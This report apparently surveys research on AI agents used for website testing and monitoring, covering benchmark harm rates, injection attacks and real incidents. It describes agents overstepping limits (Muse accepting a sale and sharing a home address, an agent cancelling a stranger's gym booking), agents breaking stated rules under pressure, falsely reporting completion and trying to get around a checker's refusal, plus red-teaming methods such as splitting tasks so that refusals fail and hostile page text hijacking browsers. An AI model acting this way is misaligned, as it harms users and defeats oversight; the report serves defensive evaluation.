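Claude Opus 4.5 did harm on 40.4% of the 141 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 62.4%, while every open model that worked without a second agent exceeded 90%. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm, which makes these rates higher than those for a single run. The difference is modest for Opus. Across all 300 tasks, it did harm in at least one run on 144 tasks (48.0%) and in all three runs on 89, so its rate for a single run was between about 36% and 42%. These models are about a year old, and newer Claude models did far less harm in SEAM, although its tasks are different.

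When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered a task once they had started it. If testing agents behave the same way, such refusals give little protection in a checkout test, where the first steps only open the shop and search for a product, and the order comes last.

Dividing the work between agents made the problem worse. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but had carried out when another model gave them to it in parts. In a repeat trial, Sonnet did harm on 27.9% of these tasks when given the original instruction and on 79.1% when given the list of smaller steps.

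Testing agents such as PinATA also divide work in this way. A component that receives only "click Delete" may lack the information that the record belongs to a customer, so the component that holds the whole test case probably has to check this. In a further trial of 80 tasks, the planning model refused 5 when it had to divide the work into parts of at most two steps, and 15 when it could hand over the whole task.

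Ding and colleagues also tried MirrorGuard, a system that monitors an agent's reasoning and intervenes when it detects danger. On 50 of the hardest tasks, it cut the harm rate of a small open model from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, so a team using it for testing might have to finish almost half of its tests by hand.

### Searching for instructions that go wrong

The previous two benchmarks rely on dangerous situations that people or programs built in advance. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, published in February 2026, instead searched for ordinary wording that leads an agent to do harm. Their system, AutoElicit, works as follows:

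1. A model takes a normal computer task and proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during it.
2. The model rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models check that the request still sounds realistic, has a safe interpretation and does not ask for the harm.
3. An agent carries out the instruction, and a model reviews what it did.
4. If the agent did no harm, the system rewords the instruction and tries again, up to ten times.

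In one case, the user wanted a remote-login account with limited access, but the agent turned on password login for every account on the machine, which made the system easier to break into. Jones and colleagues call this unintended behaviour because the agent deliberately took a harmful action that the user did not want. They exclude slips, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save". A site owner has to count both, because either can delete a record.

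With Claude Opus 4.5, the search succeeded on 85.0% of 60 starting ideas for operating-system tasks and 86.7% of 60 for tasks that used several applications. In a smaller trial of the most severe cases, it succeeded on 70–80% with the newer Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are probably too high because they rely on an automatic reviewer. In one set of severe operating-system cases with Opus 4.5, the reviewer reported harm in 93.3%, but people confirmed only 56.7%.

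These percentages do not measure how often ordinary requests cause harm. In tests of two other agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs by each agent. The search then found wording that led Haiku to cause harm for 72.5% of the operating-system ideas. A team whose requests resemble the originals would see much less harm than that, though vague requests might cause harm more often than the original wording did.

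The same problem affects benchmarks in which every task contains a hazard. The frequency of harm in real use depends on two numbers:

Harm per run = share of runs with a hazard × chance that the agent acts on the hazard

The experiments measure how often an agent does harm when a hazard is present, but not how often hazards occur in practice. If a team ran 100 tests a night and one run in 200 contained a hazard like those in SEAM, an agent with Kimi K3's rate of 37.8% would do harm about once every five nights. At GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of 3.6% on low effort, this would happen about once every eight weeks. If only one run in 10,000 contained a hazard, even Kimi K3 would do harm less than once in eight months. Reported incidents prove that agents do damage real systems, but they do not show how common hazards are, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing happened.

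The search is more useful for identifying risky instructions. Jones and colleagues found that vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much. Testing agents probably face the same risk, since they often have to remove data they created. An agent told to "remove the test data" from the classified-ads site might delete a real customer's comment because it contains the word "test". The instruction "Delete the comment titled 'Nice camera' that you posted in step 7" leaves less room for error.

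### Continuing despite warnings and rules

Some agents keep working when a task is plainly impossible or unsafe. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks that contained harmful context, missing details or contradictory goals. On average, the models set out to take the undesirable action in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. In one task, the user asks for a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition, far larger than the disk. After failing to create it through the normal menus, some agents tried powerful system commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start.

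Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the behaviour is a particular concern in testing. An agent that works around a missing "Cancel" button may hide the defect and also change something outside the test, such as an account setting.

The more recent *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven simulated organisations and 97 scenarios in which an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. For instance, it has to contact a list of customers, some of whom are marked "do not contact". The agents used command-line tools rather than a browser, and nobody was available to answer questions.

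Across 12 open models, agents broke a rule stated in an internal document in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the harness told them to keep going until the task was done and reminded them each time they stopped. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the rates were 4.7% without this pressure to finish and 8.5% with it. In 98.3% of the cases where agents under pressure broke a document rule, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool.

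Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the document rule in 1.0% of runs and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The researchers tested no closed models. They also designed the scenarios so that the agent could not fully succeed without breaking the rules, whereas most real tasks contain no such conflict.

A test of an email feature could create a conflict between the task and a restriction. If the test case says to confirm that every customer on a list receives a newsletter, and the customer database marks some of them "do not contact", an agent told to finish might message those people too. This is an inference from office tasks, but it suggests that the team should state the restriction in the test case as well as in the database. The team should also allow the agent to stop with an inconclusive verdict, because a harness that accepts only a pass or a fail may lead the agent to break the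 restriction. Half of the extra violations that Lee and colleagues measured came before any reminder, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them.

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, tested agents in web applications for programmers, shop managers and sales teams. The agents had to follow organisational policies, such as asking the user before an irreversible action and not inventing missing data. Three agents based on GPT-4o completed an average of 24.3% of the 375 tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. They therefore broke at least one policy in about 38% of the tasks they completed, although the harness had shown them the policies at every step. These agents are now old, but their results are still a reason to check how an agent completed a task, since a completion score would have counted those tasks as successes.

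*ScrapeBench* (2026), the experiment closest to website monitoring, covers 1,626 websites that prohibit automated collection of their content. Given only a simple prompt, agents often collected it anyway. When the prompt included each site's terms and its instructions to automated visitors, GPT, Claude and Gemini complied on more than 70% of the sites, but Qwen complied on only 2.9%. A team that wants to follow a competitor's prices should read the site's terms itself, since it can't count on the agent to do so.

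### Why a retry can repeat an action

An agent can also do harm by repeating an action that it believes has failed. Suppose that an agent is testing the checkout of a live shop:

1. The agent clicks "Place order", and the browser sends a request to the shop's server.
2. The server records the order and charges the card.
3. The server's reply gets lost, and the browser reports a timeout.
4. The agent concludes that the order failed and clicks "Place order" again.
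5. The server treats the second request as a new order and charges the card again.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives a similar example with a payment. Better planning does not help with this kind of error if the agent doesn't know that the first attempt worked.

A careful agent would open the order history before trying again. But as Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) explain in *RetryBench*, an empty history may mean that the first request failed for good, is still running, or has finished but doesn't appear in the history yet. Unless the site can recognise a repeated request, trying again is safe only if the first request failed for good, which the agent cannot tell from the page.

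*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat actions they were told to do exactly once. Nine models carried out tasks such as billing customers and sending emails through six simulated services, while the test system injected faults.

When a reply was lost, leading models checked before acting again and repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still running, they repeated it in 56% of cases, with GPT-6 Astra at 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%. The agents sent commands directly to the services, so the rates may differ for agents that click on web forms, but those agents face the same uncertainty after a timeout.

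Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time T when the first request has permanently failed. It must then send a second request within that time. Now suppose the first request is only slow: it takes time δ to finish, and its result takes a further time λ to appear in the order history. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees the same pages in both situations until it has sent the second request. It therefore sends the second request when the first is only slow, which duplicates the order.

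Waiting longer before checking helps if the maximum delay is short and known. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour led to exactly one action in only 84% of cases, and the average task took about 50 minutes.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. If the server receives a second request with the same label, it does not repeat the action. In Li's experiments, offering keys for every action that changes data reduced repeated actions from 28% to 4% of cases. Most of the remaining repeats happened because the agent had sent its first request without a key.

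Someone testing a website through its pages usually cannot add such a key, because the site has to build it into the form. Even if the site does this, an agent that reloads the page before retrying may get a form with a new key, and the server would then accept a second order. This is an inference, but Li saw the same result in the two cases where an agent changed the key before retrying. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) also points out that a key does not show whether the order exists. The test therefore still needs a separate check for the order before it can pass.

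Repeated actions are easy to miss because agents that repeated an action still reported the task as completed in 90% of cases. A checkout test could therefore pass even if the agent placed the order twice, unless the team counts the orders after each run.

Monitoring creates more opportunities for repeated submissions. If a monitor submits a form every five minutes and 1% of those requests time out while still running, about three submissions a day could be repeated. At the rates Li measured for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, between 0.7 and 2 a day would be. The 1% is an assumption, since Li caused the faults on purpose, but a team can find its own figure in the server's logs.

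Automatic retries add to the risk. When Li made the software around the model retry failed requests automatically, the share of cases in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The two-failure rule for alerts has a similar weakness, because the second check submits the form again. If a step that changes data times out, it is safer to stop and report an inconclusive result. When Li's agents could not check for themselves, the leading models asked a person in 87% of cases and repeated 13% of actions, compared with 28–31% of actions repeated when they could check.

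## Experiments on hostile instructions hidden in web pages

Prompt injection, unlike most of the harms described so far, requires an attacker, who places text in a page or message so that an agent will treat it as an instruction. The text may lead the agent to take a harmful action, such as sending private data to a stranger. It may also lead a testing agent to pass a broken or fraudulent page, which does not alter the site but makes the test result worthless.

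### Why a model can mistake a page for its user

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. When an agent tests the classified-ads site, the sequence contains the harness's standing instructions, the tester's test case, a record of earlier actions, and the current page. The harness labels each part with its origin, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a page's. But the labels are part of the same input, and the model has to infer from the whole sequence which parts to obey. It may get this wrong, whereas an operating system refuses a forbidden command however it is worded.

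Databases once had a similar weakness, in which a name typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never executes the name. Language models don't separate instructions from data as strictly.

An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the task. A sign-up form may ask for a date in a particular format, then tell the user to click a link in an email, and an agent must follow both instructions to test the form. The same request to click a link in an email would be suspicious during a price check.

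An injection can cause a harmful action only if the hostile text reaches the model, the model follows it, the agent has enough access to carry it out, and no safeguard stops it. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for the user. An injection that causes a false test verdict requires much less access, because any testing agent can report a pass.

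### Where testers and monitors read strangers' text

At step 8 of the classified-ads test, the agent scrolls through the comments to find its own. Anyone with an account on the live site can post comments. A staging site filled with a copy of production data contains the same comments, so the agent may read text the team doesn't control even if the team owns all of the application's code.

Changing which parts of a page an agent reads does not remove the risk from hostile instructions. *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, by Google's Chrome developers, explains that these instructions can appear in the visible layout, the page structure, or the tools a site offers to agents, and at any step of a task. An agent that uses only screenshots avoids some hidden text but can still read hostile instructions visible in the images.

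Agents that monitor third-party sites can be attacked repeatedly. An agent that visits a competitor's page every hour gives the page's owner 24 chances a day to feed it hostile instructions, and the owner can change the text between visits. The attacker doesn't need to know who is monitoring the page, since text on a public page can affect every agent that reads it.

Logged-in sessions increase the risk further. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's pages under a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent can get around this rule without breaking it, by reading a private message on one site and typing it into another, as a person could.

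### Measured attack success

Anthropic published its most detailed browser results in July 2026, in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 5. The test uses 129 web environments that Anthropic kept out of the model's training and selected because the agent always sees the attack in them. A program checks whether the attack succeeded. The rates therefore measure how often attacks succeed once an agent has seen hostile text, not how often agents encounter it.

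The table compares this test with Anthropic's computer-use test and a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. "Adaptive" means the attacker could refine the attacks during development or testing. The Opus 5 results are with thinking switched on. The GPT-6 Astra result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacks | Safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
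| Browser, 129 environments | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per environment | Adaptive | Off | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 environments |
| Browser, 129 environments | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per environment | Adaptive | On | None |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Adaptive | Off | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Adaptive | On | 0.25% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
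| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | Fixed | Off | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | Fixed | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

The two Gray Swan results are not a fair comparison between Claude and GPT. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 20.0% on the smaller set in Anthropic's card and 27.0% on the larger set in OpenAI's, so the larger set may be harder. Both sets mix browser-like tasks with programming and other tool use, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for browsing.

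OpenAI also tested Astra against OpenAI's own automated attacker. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in third-party content, succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the 3.77% figure measures successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The same is true of the 0.21% figure.

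Another OpenAI experiment is closer to website monitoring. An agent with a browsing task came across a simulated message board whose posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate is a poor guide to how often it would follow such instructions on ordinary message boards.

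A more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts in Anthropic's browser test, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the computer-use test the order was reversed, with rates of 0.82% for Mythos 5 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5. Because the ranking of models can change with how the agent works, a team needs results for the way its own agent works.

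The newer Claude Opus 5.5 performed at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Teams that run checks every few minutes may prefer a cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly in tasks that involve operating a screen.

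### Independent attackers and detectors

The Gray Swan benchmark grew out of a public competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and met conditions for concealing it, so a user who read only the agent's final message might not have noticed anything wrong.

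The participants could see the full conversation, which a stranger who plants text on a website cannot, and this probably made their attacks more successful. However, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked in 44–81% of trials against other models, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who succeeds against a leading model can therefore reuse the same attack against many others.

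*BrowseSafe++* (2026) provides a benchmark for both detectors and agents, with 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether a hostile instruction is present. The harmless pages let testers count false alarms. The benchmark also includes a system that revises an attack after each failure, up to a fixed number of rounds, to guard against detectors that have only learned the published examples. The researchers warn that attacks on real sites may follow a different pattern, so a good score may not carry over to deployment. They add that results can depend on how a harness represents the page, since a detector can't flag content that the harness has removed.

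### How the figures have changed

Anthropic's computer-use test shows progress most clearly, although the attacker may have changed between editions. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The single-attempt rate fell to 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and 0.54% for Opus 5.

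Comparing browser results across different tests is misleading. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved safeguards of its browser extension. Six months later, attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded 31.5% of the time. Opus 4.8 was not necessarily more vulnerable, because Anthropic had switched from an automated attacker to attacks by professional testers in the 129 environments. On the newer test, the rate fell to 3.70% with Opus 5.

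### From one hostile page to a hundred

Even an attack that rarely succeeds can pose a large risk if an agent encounters it often. If an agent follows the hostile instructions on 1% of hostile pages, and each page is an independent trial, its chance of being hijacked at least once over 100 such pages is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Repeated attempts at the same attack are often not independent. If the same text appears on all 100 pages and the agent either always falls for it or never does, the overall risk remains 1%. Anthropic's results show a milder version of this. If each attempt against Opus 5 had had an independent 3.70% chance of success, ten attempts per environment would have succeeded at least once in about 31% of the environments, or 40 of the 129. They did so in only 11. In those 11, about four in ten attempts succeeded.

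Older Gray Swan figures, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show the same pattern over repeated attempts. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Assuming independence overstates the danger here, but it can also understate it, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

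For an agent that repeatedly monitors one page, the average attack success rate matters less than whether instructions hidden on that page can hijack it. If they can, the agent may fail on many visits in a row, including the second check a team uses to confirm an alarm.

The risk also depends on how common hostile pages are, as with hazards in ordinary tasks. If a team's agents read 1,000 different third-party pages a day, one page in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of attacks succeed, an attack would succeed about once in 1,000 days. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and surveys of the web give only a rough idea of the real one.

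### Hostile text on real websites

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion pages each month. The news site SecurityWeek reports that the researchers looked for known patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive covers blogs, forums and comment sections. Google left out social media.

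Most of the prompt injections Google found were crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* attributes them mainly to individual site owners who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. A few pages tried to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. A summary on daily.dev also lists attempts to steal data and influence search results, and reports a 32% rise in detections of malicious text between November 2025 and February 2026.

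That growth deserves attention, but a percentage without the underlying count does not show how likely an agent is to encounter an attack. Google's method probably missed attacks with unfamiliar wording, and an archive of mostly static public pages doesn't include attacks that people plant inside accounts or in private messages.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more deliberate abuse in *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* describes the targets as systems that summarise pages, review advertisements or process web content automatically. Ad review is the closest of these to testing, because the system judges whether a page is acceptable. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* calls one case the first observed evasion of an AI ad reviewer, whereas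 IlSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco* refers only to attempts. Whether or not the evasion succeeded, attackers already have a motive to influence an AI system's verdicts as well as its actions.

In a demonstration, researchers at the browser company Brave showed that a comment under a Reddit post could hijack Perplexity's Comet browser when the user had only asked for a summary. Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* reports that the agent then opened the user's account page and email. Testing any site with comments exposes an agent to the same kind of content.

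In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser. The user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter, and the newsletter's page led the agent to message every contact in the user's logged-in WhatsApp account. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing a purchase on Amazon, but Amazon's shopping assistant completed it at the agent's request. Zenity had told OpenAI of its findings in January, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas. The demonstration shows that a complete product could fail even with its safeguards on, but not that criminals had used the attack or that it still works.

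### Defences and their costs

Developers train models on attacks to teach them to ignore hostile instructions. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to search for new attacks. Training adds no delay when the agent runs, and it protects every product built on the model. However, it only makes attacks less likely to succeed and does not enforce a limit on what the agent can do. A model that resists familiar attacks may still fail on new ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training influenced its resistance more than its general ability did, so buying a more powerful model does not replace this training.

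A classifier can check each page for hostile instructions before the model acts on it. In the computer-use test, Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls "probes", reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%. However, at least one attempt succeeded in 8 of the 14 scenarios with probes, compared with 7 without them, so in this test the probes gave no added protection against an attacker who could keep trying.

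Classifiers also raise false alarms. For the team whose agents read 1,000 pages a day, with one in 10,000 hostile, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would interrupt about ten checks a day and produce about 100 false flags for each hostile page. Marking off untrusted text is less disruptive. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, but it works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted.

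A second model or a classifier can compare each action the agent proposes with the user's task and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines such a check with probes. In the browser test, it cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or about one in 1,290. This suggests that the software around a model can matter more than the model's own resistance to hostile instructions.

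A second layer of defense, like a repeated check, helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first, so Anthropic designed its layers to act at different points. Anthropic's browser table omits Claude Cowork with probes but without auto mode, so teams using that setting can't rely on the zero result.

Checking actions takes time and computing power. OpenAI monitors all external uses of Astra that involve tools and acknowledges a "significant compute cost", though this monitoring looks for all kinds of misbehaviour. A blocked agent may also look for another way to act. After OpenAI's checking model, Auto-review, had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did.

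Such a checker is hard to use in testing, because a test case may require the agent to delete a record or place an order. False verdicts are even harder to stop, because reporting that a page passed is an ordinary action for a tester, so the checker has no suspicious action to block. The Gray Swan scenarios concern thefts, destruction and payments, and their success rates do not measure how often hostile text can change a verdict.

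A browser can apply something like the same-origin policy to an agent by recording which sites a task involves and refusing to carry information from one to another. An agent checking a competitor's prices then could not post the contents of the user's email on the competitor's site, even after a successful injection. For tests that legitimately cross sites, such as a purchase that passes through a bank's login page, someone has to list the sites in advance. The policy also does not prevent harm within a single site, where a hostile comment could still lead the agent to delete a listing. Separate test accounts and network restrictions address more of that risk.

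A harness can separate reading from acting by giving the untrusted page to a model that has no tools and can answer only in a fixed form. At step 8 of the classified-ads test, this model would return "comment present: yes" or "comment present: no". A second model, which controls the browser but never sees the comments, would then decide what to do next. Hostile text could still make the first model answer wrongly, but its instructions would not reach the second. The protection is weaker if the first model can return free text, because that text could include the hostile instruction. The separation is also hard to apply when an agent needs to see a page to click on it, and it makes the agent less able to handle unexpected pop-ups.

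Researchers at the security company Forcepoint consider an agent that only summarises pages low-risk and one that can send email or make payments a high-impact target, according to IlSoftware.it. This is right about damage to accounts but understates the risk in monitoring, where a read-only agent that wrongly reports that a site is healthy can leave an outage or a fraudulent page unnoticed. Teams can check the agent's most important verdicts with a conventional script, which has no language model for hostile text to manipulate.

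### Whether developers expect a solution

OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for agent security. In December 2025, the company said such attacks were unlikely ever to disappear completely and compared them to scams aimed at people. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that the attacks might never be fully mitigated.

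The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful, basing its headline on Anthropic's result that no attacks succeeded in 129 environments. Anthropic's Boris Cherny made the narrower claim that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The evidence supports Cherny's wording better than the headline. Even if attackers could break 2.3% of environments like these, a sample of 129 would contain no breakable ones about 5% of the time, so the test cannot rule out a rate of around 2%. Anthropic's testers also had only ten attempts at each environment. However, Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. The remaining chance of a harmful action may be small enough to accept for a monitor that reads public pages without a login,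 but if the monitor is signed in to a bank or a customer database, a single successful attack could cost far more than the monitoring saves.

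## Incidents and user accounts of agents acting on live websites

Outside the laboratory, evidence about agents on live websites comes from user accounts, bug reports and published incidents. Few of these concern software testing or monitoring. Most people who publicly describe a failure either develop agents or were using one to shop, make bookings or send messages. Their experience is still relevant to testing because their agents work with the same kinds of pages and harnesses as testing agents.

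### What users say goes wrong

For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) screened 1,850 Reddit posts and kept 221 about the unintended consequences of agents that operate graphical interfaces. They also interviewed 14 people who had used such agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use. They sorted the failures into four stages.

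| Stage | Typical failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The agent misunderstands the instruction or plans badly | It created a survey when the user wanted a spreadsheet; it read the brand name "Yidiandian" as its literal meaning, "a little bit" |
| Action | The agent clicks on the wrong thing or cannot operate the page | It stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage; it ordered two items without telling the user |
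| Output | The result is wrong or of little use | It chose flights on the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th; it invented email addresses |
| Feedback | The agent does not notice or correct its error, or takes too long | It kept selecting the wrong spreadsheet column; it opened and left the same settings menu again and again |

One interviewee found that agents often missed buttons that appear for only a few seconds, because each response took about five seconds. The green bar in the classified-ads test poses the same problem.

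One Reddit user's agent got stuck in a daily error and kept creating new messages about it after the user told it to stop. A scheduled monitor with this fault would send its owner a large number of unwanted messages.

Users most often complained of lost time, lost money and extra work. One user's agent took over two hours on a task that takes three minutes by hand, and another user paid almost $3 for a picture of a cat. Zhang and colleagues also list privacy and security consequences, but many of these are fears, such as that an agent stays logged in after its task or might wipe a disk. Users say the lost recording and the double order did happen.

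Users responded by writing longer and more exact instructions, watching the agent, and insisting on confirming sensitive actions. Some capped the time or tokens a task could use. Others gave the agent invented personal data, ran it on a separate device, or refused to use it with confidential documents. Frequent confirmations left some users feeling they might as well do the task themselves.

Zhang and colleagues did not try to measure how common these failures are. Their search terms included "mistake" and "fault", and they removed posts that described no problem. The agents also date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer agents are faster and click more accurately, but the models in the original OSWorld 2.0 tests still lost track of constraints and skipped verification. Problems with understanding and self-correction have therefore probably persisted after many of the clicking problems were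 fixed.

### Faults in the harness

A user often can't tell whether the model or the harness caused a failure. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) examines the harness for failures in which the agent's record of the task no longer matches the live screen.

A user told the desktop agent UI-TARS-desktop to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the message correctly, but its own transparent status window covered the "Send" button, so the click landed on that window and the message never went out. In a test of the messaging feature, this failure would look like a defect in WhatsApp.

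Shao and colleagues chose 40 open-source applications, of which 16 operate web pages, 17 desktops and 7 phones. They narrowed about 2,000 issue reports to 208 candidates. They confirmed 99 failures, using the developers' discussions and fixes for closed issues and running 62 tasks 20 times each for open ones. They then searched the other applications for the same mistakes and reproduced each match, which raised the total to 335.

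| Stage of the loop | Fault in the harness | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Observing (88 failures) | Accepts a target or a result that does not exist | 33% |
| | Points to the wrong place on the screen | 38% |
| | Leaves out relevant parts of the screen's state | 18% |
| Planning (104) | Continues without checking for progress | 65% |
| | Does not stop at a barrier such as a CAPTCHA | 5% |
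| | Sends the model more data than it can process | 48% |
| Acting (82) | Cannot match the model's command to a valid action | 63% |
| | Changes the meaning of a command | 25% |
| | Acts before the page or program is ready | 33% |
| Feedback (61) | Reports success before the screen has changed | 20% |
| | Mishandles a lost session, closed window or error | 58% |

In 119 of the 335 failures, the agent did the wrong thing without an error that stopped the run. For example, an agent called gemini-browser reported saving a file that it had not written. In a test of a download button, this mistake could lead the agent to pass a button that does nothing.

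Other faults lead to false alarms. SeeAct, the agent that Chevrot and colleagues first adapted for testing, failed to find a table column that was visible only after scrolling sideways. It repeatedly concluded that the column was missing and gave up. An agent acting on an outdated screen can also submit a form twice.

The count of 335 failures does not measure how often the applications fail. About 70% of the failures came from the search for matching mistakes, so a common mistake counts once for each application that contains it. The researchers also chose applications with enough issue reports to study, and excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of unstable conditions. They found at least two types of fault in 90% of the applications, but a fault in the code may affect every run or only one in a thousand.

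Shao and colleagues also built a tool that searches a harness's code for missing checks. On 20 other applications, it reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real, and missed 26 known ones. A team could use such a tool to decide which parts of an open-source harness to review. The tool found none of the cases in which an agent failed to stop at a security barrier, because these appear only when the agent runs.

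### Unwanted changes in real accounts

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent's chosen action caused harm or served an attacker. Coding agents account for 67 and browser agents for 17. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone in real use, 62 involved no attacker.

In September 2026, technology reviewer Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, manage his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. According to Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item*, Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without asking him. The buyer waited about 20 minutes while Muse replied from Robb's account as if he had arrived. The buyer then left and posted a negative review. Robb learned what had happened only late that night,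 when Muse told him.

Daily Pakistan gives the price as $10, while Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* gives $600 and mentions an error in how the price was displayed. Robb called it a "lowball price", which fits $10 better.

Robb had set Muse's permission to "Always", but expected it to ask before accepting an offer. Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and promised a clearer permission prompt. Robb told Muse not to agree to another pickup without his confirmation. A tester could make a similar mistake by permanently allowing an agent to send messages for one test, then running another in which the messages reach real customers.

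In another case, an agent removed a stranger from a waiting list. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to book gym classes through OpenClaw, software that turns a model into an agent. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel someone else's reservation, and removed the person in first place. Bird told it to undo the change, but it could not put the member back on the list.

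The agent exploited weak access controls in the booking software and may not have clicked through web pages. The case is still relevant to testers because Bird asked a question and the agent answered it by changing live data. If a tester asks an agent whether one customer can cancel another's order, the agent may cancel a real order to find out.

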